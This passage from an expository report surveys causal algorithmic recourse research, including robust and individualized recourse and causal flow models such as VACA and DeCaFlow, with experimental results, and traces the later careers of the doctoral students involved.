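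Both remedies still assume that someone knows the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, and that there are no hidden confounders. Karimi's current group at the University of Waterloo has since addressed the first assumption. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant whose data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other, but one that takes slightly more effort, changing both savings and debt, works under both.

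Li and colleagues developed one method that requires an action to work under every candidate graph, and another that requires it to work under a chosen share of them. In a simulation with 20 variables and 20 possible graphs, the first method offered advice to 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251. Requiring success under only 80% of the graphs raised the number of people with advice to 436, but the advice worked for only 184. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so that check would not have alerted a lender with only such models to the failures.

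### Unequal effort

Recourse can also be unfair even when predictions are fair, as von Kügelgen and colleagues show with an example. Suppose two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are twice as spread out, and a classifier correctly approves everyone above the average. It makes no errors, so there is no disparate mistreatment. Yet rejected members of the group with the wider spread need, on average, twice as large a rise in income to be approved.

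They call recourse fair at the group level if the least effort needed to change the decision is, on average, the same in each group. They call it fair at the individual level if each person would have needed the same effort had she belonged to another group. They use the causal model to work out how her other features would have differed. Recourse can be fair at the group level but not at the individual level, because advantages and disadvantages can cancel out in the average.

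In a simulation with linear causal effects, ordinary logistic regression was 89.5% accurate, and the largest individual difference in the effort needed to change a decision was 2.11. Using only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect removed this difference, but accuracy fell to 67.3%. Adding the noise terms of the other features restored accuracy to 89.5% and kept the individual difference at zero, but the gap between group averages was 0.77, compared with 0.53 for ordinary logistic regression. The simulation also used the true noise terms, which a real lender would have to estimate.

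Von Kügelgen and colleagues found unequal recourse in census data too, and suggested that changing the classifier isn't always the best response. If recourse is harder for one group because of wider social conditions, subsidies or tax breaks might address the cause more directly.

### Faster and more personal advice

Causal recourse is slow to compute because each applicant requires a new search through every combination of features to change and the possible new values of each. *CARMA* (Majumdar and Valera, 2024) replaces this search with neural networks. One network chooses which features to change and another chooses by how much, while a causal generative model calculates the effects. Training favors actions that change the decision with little effort, so it doesn't require examples of ideal advice. Once trained, CARMA can make a recommendation almost immediately. It needs the causal graph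 but not the equations, and it only works with classifiers whose output changes smoothly, which excludes ordinary decision trees.

A quickly computed recommendation may still be useless to the person who receives it. The 2020 framework of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera treats each action as a change to a single variable and leaves actions that change several for later work. Finding a better-paid job, for example, changes both income and length of employment, a point they credit to Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, who wrote about the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. The framework also assumes that if most people can change a feature, everyone can.

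Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) address the second problem in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, part of Valera's SAML project. In their system, iCARMA, people specify in advance which features they can't change and how difficult the others would be to change. The researchers had no data on real preferences, so they used simulated ones. They compared iCARMA with an exact search that used the true equations and was restricted to plausible results, meaning combinations of features at least as likely in the data as the person's original ones.

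| Features a person can change | Exact search: advice that works | iCARMA: advice that works | iCARMA: plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

There is often no realistic advice for people who can change only one or two things. iCARMA still produces recommendations for them, but many lead to unusual combinations of features. Once trained, it takes about ten minutes for a task that took the exact search over two hours.

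Asking people to rank features by difficulty did less damage. With one way of converting ranks into costs, the share of people whose advice included their least preferred feature fell from 85% to 3%, but the share of plausible results also fell, from 89% to 53%.

Budde and colleagues also tested what happens when groups differ in which features they can change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' guarantee of individual fairness assumes that they do not. Budde and colleagues assigned race to simulated applicants at random, so that it had no effect on their finances, and let it influence only which two features each applicant could change. This alone produced racial gaps in the cost and plausibility of advice. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed these gaps.

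### Approval without improvement, and advice that expires

Suppose a bank's classifier favours people with a landline because they have tended to repay. Getting a landline might win someone a loan without making her any more likely to repay it. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) makes this kind of objection to causal recourse and proposes recommending actions that improve the person's real situation as well as the prediction.

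The objection is strong because the 2020 formula only requires the classifier's decision to change. A borrower who then defaults may be worse off than if the bank had refused her. The bank would also have reason to retrain its classifier, and the same advice could then fail for the next applicant. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) offers a partial answer from outside the group. It models how actions affect the features and the true outcome, and gives conditions under which a stable policy exists that accounts for these responses. But it still assumes a known causal model.

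Recourse can also become invalid over time, as De Toni, Teso and colleagues argue in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). The man in the German credit example would have to wait a year, by which time his circumstances and the bank's rule could both have changed. If the noise terms include outside conditions that may change between applications, the 2020 paper on imperfect knowledge recommends the method based on similar people, which doesn't hold those terms fixed. This covers changes in circumstances, but not a new classifier.

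Plecko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise existing approaches for treating the result as a counterfactual about a fixed person, when the same person faces a second decision, possibly under different conditions. That is a little harsh on the 2020 paper, which discusses this case. But the paper's two methods either keep a noise term fixed or redraw it, and most people's circumstances probably fall somewhere in between.

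### Spread and practical use

The causal approach was unusual when it appeared. A 2021 review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the only method that its authors knew of that worked with any classifier and based recourse on structural causal models. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2022) gave the field a common reference. *CARLA* (2021), a Python library for comparing recourse methods, cites MACE, both 2020 papers on causal recourse and an early version of the survey. The benchmark *RecourseBench* (2026) also cites the survey.

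Citations are a fairly weak measure of influence because many are routine, so criticism of causal recourse is better evidence. König and colleagues designed their method to correct causal recourse, and researchers with no obvious tie to Valera were still reworking its foundations in 2026. The general formulation seems to have spread further than any of the group's software.

Majumdar and Valera wrote in 2024 that causal recourse "has seen limited practical use", which they attributed to the difficulty of the computation. None of the experiments described here followed real applicants as they acted on the advice. The MACE paper cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a source of a right to explanation, but such a right wouldn't legally require causal recourse, because a lender could explain a decision with an ordinary counterfactual, without any causal model. Budde and colleagues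 say that deployment would still require methods that can handle incomplete causal knowledge and hidden confounders, and a reliable way to find out what people can change.

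## The doctoral students: their research and where they went

Five doctoral students did much of the research described so far: Amir-Hossein Karimi, Pablo Sánchez-Martín, Adrián Javaloy, Miriam Rateike and Ayan Majumdar. At least three of them had a second supervisor outside the group, so the group shares the credit for their theses. Their work also includes the group's causal generative models, which learn from data what an action would change. Causal recourse needs such models because nobody knows the true causal equations.

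### Amir-Hossein Karimi

Schölkopf and Valera jointly supervised Karimi at the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, according to Saarland University's *Amir-Hossein Karimi*. ETH Zurich awarded him a doctorate in 2023 for his thesis on the causal consistency, fairness and robustness of recourse, *Advances in Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, 2023). He had also worked with Kiarash Mohammadi, Gilles Barthe and Valera on the problem that made MACE slow. Their 2021 method finds the nearest counterfactual for a neural network, with a guarantee, about as fast as gradient-based methods.

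Karimi is now an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he holds a chair in trustworthy AI. His university page, *Amir-Hossein Karimi*, which lists his courses up to 2026, describes research on AI systems that can recover from poor decisions, on evaluating safety and factuality, and on combining human and machine strengths. His group still studies recourse, including in its 2026 work on uncertain causal graphs, but his research is now much broader.

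Karimi also belongs to the AI existential safety community of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In his undated statement for the institute, *Amir-Hossein Karimi*, he writes that automated systems have raised unforeseen concerns about robustness, fairness, security and privacy, which "call for human oversight". His example of research related to existential safety is recourse, which he presents as a way to foster trust in AI by helping people recover from unfavourable automated decisions with little effort.

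The link to existential safety is fairly loose. Recourse helps a person meet a system's criteria without changing the system, whereas existential safety is largely about whether people can correct or stop a system that behaves badly. The statement doesn't discuss extinction or loss of control. The two subjects share the broader aim of keeping people able to respond to machine decisions.

### Pablo Sánchez-Martín and VACA

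Sánchez-Martín started his doctorate in September 2019 under Valera and Sonja Utz of the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, according to Saarland University's *Pablo Sánchez*. He was mainly interested in interpretable and robust methods for real-world data, especially from social networks. In a 2024 study of Twitter, he, Utz and Valera concluded that only a minority of users could plausibly learn who in their network knows what just by seeing other people's posts. A search did not find his current position.

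His main contribution to the group's causal research is VACA, which Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera (2021) introduced. Sánchez-Martín and Rateike contributed equally. VACA takes non-experimental data and the complete causal graph as input. It assumes that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden confounders, but nothing about the form of the equations.

VACA is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder summarises each record as a few hidden numbers and a decoder rebuilds the record from them. VACA gives each variable its own hidden number, which serves as the noise term. Both networks pass information only along the arrows of the causal graph. If an arrow runs from salary to savings, the decoder can use salary's hidden number to rebuild savings, but it can't use savings' hidden number to rebuild salary.

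To estimate what would happen if everyone had savings of 20, VACA deletes the arrow from salary to savings, encodes 20 as the hidden number for savings, draws salary's hidden number at random and decodes both. The distribution of salaries stays the same, as it should if the savings were a gift. For a counterfactual about one person, VACA takes the remaining hidden numbers from that person's record instead of drawing them at random.

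Each layer of VACA's decoder carries information one arrow further, so the decoder needs at least as many layers as there are arrows in the longest causal path. Networks of this type tend to perform worse as they get deeper, so long causal paths are a problem for VACA.

Sanchez-Martin and colleagues tested VACA on simulated loan data with seven variables. They measured the distance between the predicted and true distributions after an intervention, where zero is a perfect match. VACA scored 6.9, and CAREFL, an earlier method, scored 27.4. The approach that Karimi and colleagues had used for recourse, which trains a separate network for each variable, scored 213.7, probably because errors in one variable carry over to the variables it affects. VACA had no such advantage on counterfactuals, where its squared error on simulated census data was 5.3, against 1.2 for CAREFL.

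The researchers also used VACA to audit classifiers trained on the German credit data. Changing an applicant's sex, along with everything VACA predicted would follow from it, shifted an ordinary classifier's predictions by 14 percentage points. A second classifier, trained on VACA's hidden variables without the one for sex, performed about as well, and its predictions shifted by only 0.5 points. But VACA supplied both the second classifier's inputs and the counterfactuals for the audit, so this is not an independent test.

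### Adrián Javaloy and causal normalizing flows

Javaloy did his doctorate with Valera, first in Tübingen and then in Saarbrücken. His 2024 dissertation, *Meet my expectations*, is about how a network's training affects its trustworthiness, and it received summa cum laude in March 2025. *RotoGrad* (2021), which he wrote with Valera, trains one network on several tasks and adjusts the size and direction of each task's training signal so the tasks interfere less with one another.

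Javaloy has been a postdoc in Antonio Vergari's lab at the University of Edinburgh since October 2024, and his homepage lists papers from there up to May 2026. The newest are about general mathematical tools for machine learning. *COPA* (2025), which he wrote with Vergari and Valera, has the clearest link to the group's agenda. It is about comparing models by several goals that have no common scale. The same difficulty arises in SAML when weighing a bank's profit against an applicant's benefit.

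His main causal work began with Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*. They replaced VACA's autoencoder with a normalizing flow, a neural network that runs in both directions, from data to noise terms and back. In its simplest form, the flow calculates

uᵢ = μᵢ + exp(sᵢ) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is a variable and uᵢ is its noise term. The network works out the shift μᵢ and the scale sᵢ from the direct causes of xᵢ alone. For the earlier equation, savings = 0.3 × salary + U₂, the right solution is μ = −0.3 × salary and s = 0, which gives u = savings − 0.3 × salary.

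Training looks for the network that makes the recorded data most probable, using

log p(x) = log p(u) + log |det J|

where J is the table of how much each noise term changes with each variable. The first part favours noise terms that look like independent draws from a simple distribution. The second part corrects for stretching, since otherwise the network could score well by squeezing all the data into the most probable region.

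Javaloy and colleagues relied on a theorem by Xi and Bloem-Reddy that if a flow reproduces the data distribution exactly, each of its noise terms is a relabelled version of the true one. For instance, the flow might return 2 × U₂ instead of U₂, but this doesn't change any answers because the flow reverses the doubling when it maps the noise back to data.

This is consistent with Karimi and colleagues' proof that no data can settle what would have happened to an individual, because the theorem applies only to models in which each variable always rises with its own noise term. In one of the two models in Karimi's proof, under some conditions, a variable falls as its noise term rises. Data can't rule out such a reversal, so the accuracy of the flow's counterfactuals depends on this assumption.

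To carry out an intervention, the flow keeps its equations and changes the noise. The applicant with a salary of 40 and savings of 15 has noise terms of 40 and 3. To find what she would have saved on a salary of 50, the method changes salary's noise term to 50, keeps the 3 for savings, and runs the flow back to the data. This gives savings of 18, the same as the earlier calculation with the true equations. If a gift raises her savings to 20 instead, the noise term for savings becomes 20 − 12 = 8 and her salary stays at 40. For questions about a whole population, the method repeats this for many simulated people. The method works only for values that could plausibly occur in the data.

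The flow also avoids VACA's trouble with long causal paths. Suppose that

x₁ = u₁, x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂, x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃

As a function of the noise alone, x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃, which includes every earlier noise term. Solving for u₃ from the data gives u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂, which uses only x₃ and its direct cause, x₂. A flow built from data to noise therefore needs only one layer, however long the causal path.

The method needs less causal knowledge than VACA. The user need only supply an order in which no variable comes before its causes, although the full graph gives better estimates. If the relationships within a set of variables are unknown, the flow can treat the set as a single block. The method still assumes smooth, reversible equations, no causal cycles and no hidden confounders.

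Javaloy and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated data. The table shows the typical error in the estimated average effect of an intervention.

| Simulated data | Causal flow | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, all connected | 0.12 | 0.12 | 4.78 |
| 9 variables, in two chains | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 4 variables, with a misleading correlation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

VACA also took at least 50 times as long to train. But an outside comparison in *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) ranked the methods differently. Their software generates causal models at random, and they tested the methods on 500 models per setting, with five questions per model. The next table shows the mean squared error for average effects and includes a rival method based on diffusion models.

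| Setting | Causal flow | VACA | VACA runs that failed | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations, 15–20 variables | 0.463 | 0.421 | 53% | 0.153 |
| Neural network equations, 15–20 variables | 0.016 | 0.009 | 5% | 0.028 |
| Neural network equations, 20–25 variables | 0.016 | 0.009 | 12% | 0.027 |
| The same, with 50 records instead of 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0% | 0.078 |

When VACA ran successfully, it was more accurate than the flow that was meant to improve on it. Its averages presumably leave out the failed runs, which would make it look better than it is, and Panayiotou and colleagues warn against generalizing from these settings. They also found that the 11 causal models from the 2023 flow paper cover only a narrow part of the range that their own software generates. The flow's superiority over VACA is therefore much less certain than it appeared in 2023, although VACA is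 hard to rely on because it fails on half of the linear models.

The flow was also weak on yes-or-no variables. In one setting with 10–15 of them, its error on counterfactuals was 0.52, against 0.20 for the diffusion method, though the flow ran about 16 times faster. Data about loan applicants usually includes many such variables.

### DeCaFlow and hidden confounders

A more serious problem for lending is the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. Take the earlier example of unrecorded family wealth:

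salary = wealth + U₁

savings = 0.3 × salary + 0.5 × wealth + U₂

If wealth and U₁ vary equally, people who earn 10 more have 5.5 more in savings on average. A raise of 10 would add only 3 to savings, because it doesn't change family wealth. A causal flow trained on salary and savings alone would learn the 5.5 and overestimate the effect of a raise.

*DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) extended the flow to cases like this. Almodóvar, who shares first authorship with Javaloy, is a doctoral candidate at UPM, a university in Madrid, and visited Saarland as a researcher, according to his *CV*.

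The method needs ordinary records and a causal graph that shows where the hidden factors act. Almodóvar and colleagues combine a causal flow with variational inference, the technique behind VACA's encoder. One part of the model estimates likely values of the hidden factor from the recorded variables, and the flow uses them as an additional cause. To simulate an intervention on salary, the model samples wealth from its distribution in the population, sets the salary, and calculates savings from both. Wealth no longer varies with salary, so a raise of 10 should add 3 to savings.

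This works only if the data contains enough information about the hidden factor. For family wealth, the proxies might be the applicant's postcode or her parents' occupations. Almodóvar and colleagues also proved that a counterfactual question has a definite answer whenever the matching question about an intervention does.

The guarantees cover only continuous variables, which is a limitation for credit data, where so much is recorded as categories. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025), which deals with data about places, notes this restriction and adds that DeCaFlow does not apply to such data. DeCaFlow also relies on someone to draw the graph's arrows, as VACA and the original flow do, and it can't correct a wrong graph.

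Researchers elsewhere are building on the flows. *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) uses Javaloy's software library, mostly with its default settings, to develop a version for records with missing values.

### Miriam Rateike

Rateike's doctoral research is on algorithmic fairness and feedback loops, in which decisions change the data that later decisions rely on. As an ELLIS student, she spent six weeks in Amsterdam in 2023 with Patrick Forré, her co-author on long-term fairness. She joined IBM Research Africa in Nairobi in November 2024, after an internship there the year before.

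It is unclear which university will award Miriam Rateike's doctorate. An undated IBM Research profile lists her as a last-year doctoral student at Saarland University, but her homepage now lists the University of Tübingen. The homepage listed Saarland in 2025, so she has probably changed her registration. Neither page mentions a completed doctorate.

At IBM, Rateike has moved towards studying the internals of large language models. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, a 2023 workshop paper, looks for signs that a model is presenting false statements as fact. It searches the model's activations, the numbers that the network produces as it processes text, and does not need a label for every example. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, which her colleague Celia Cintas presented in October 2025, studies where in a model the activations represent different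 personas. Researchers have to find this structure after training because, unlike in VACA, no designer decides in advance what each hidden number stands for.

Rateike has also worked on law. In May 2024 she visited Michèle Finck's chair for law and artificial intelligence, and in June 2025 she presented *Robustness in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but what counts as appropriate is still largely undecided. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a separate analysis, argues that the Act doesn't define robustness precisely enough, and that it is uncertain how much detail the technical standards will add. Rateike's legal work examines, as a regulatory requirement, the robustness that Valera's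 group tries to build into models.

### Ayan Majumdar, current members and Zafar

Valera supervises Majumdar together with Krishna Gummadi of MPI-SWS, who co-wrote the paper on disparate mistreatment. Majumdar has worked on both of the group's best-known subjects, with papers on learning from rejected applicants, on loan terms, and on the recourse systems CARMA and iCARMA. Saarland University counts the papers on loan terms and personalised recourse among SAML's results. Majumdar was still a doctoral student in mid-2026.

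Several current members work on generative models more generally. Huyen Vo, a doctoral student under Valera, studies how to train models that combine different kinds of data, such as images and text, according to Saarland University's *Huyen Khanh Vo*. María Martínez-García joined after a doctorate on machine learning for medicine. She is first author on a 2026 paper, listed in Saarland University's *Publications*, on generative models that people can steer by switching understandable concepts on or off. These projects continue the group's work on interpretability and robustness but have less to do with loans or bail.

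Muhammad Bilal Zafar, first author on the disparate mistreatment paper, was a doctoral student at MPI-SWS while Valera was a postdoc there, but he was never a student in her group. He later became a professor at Ruhr University Bochum.
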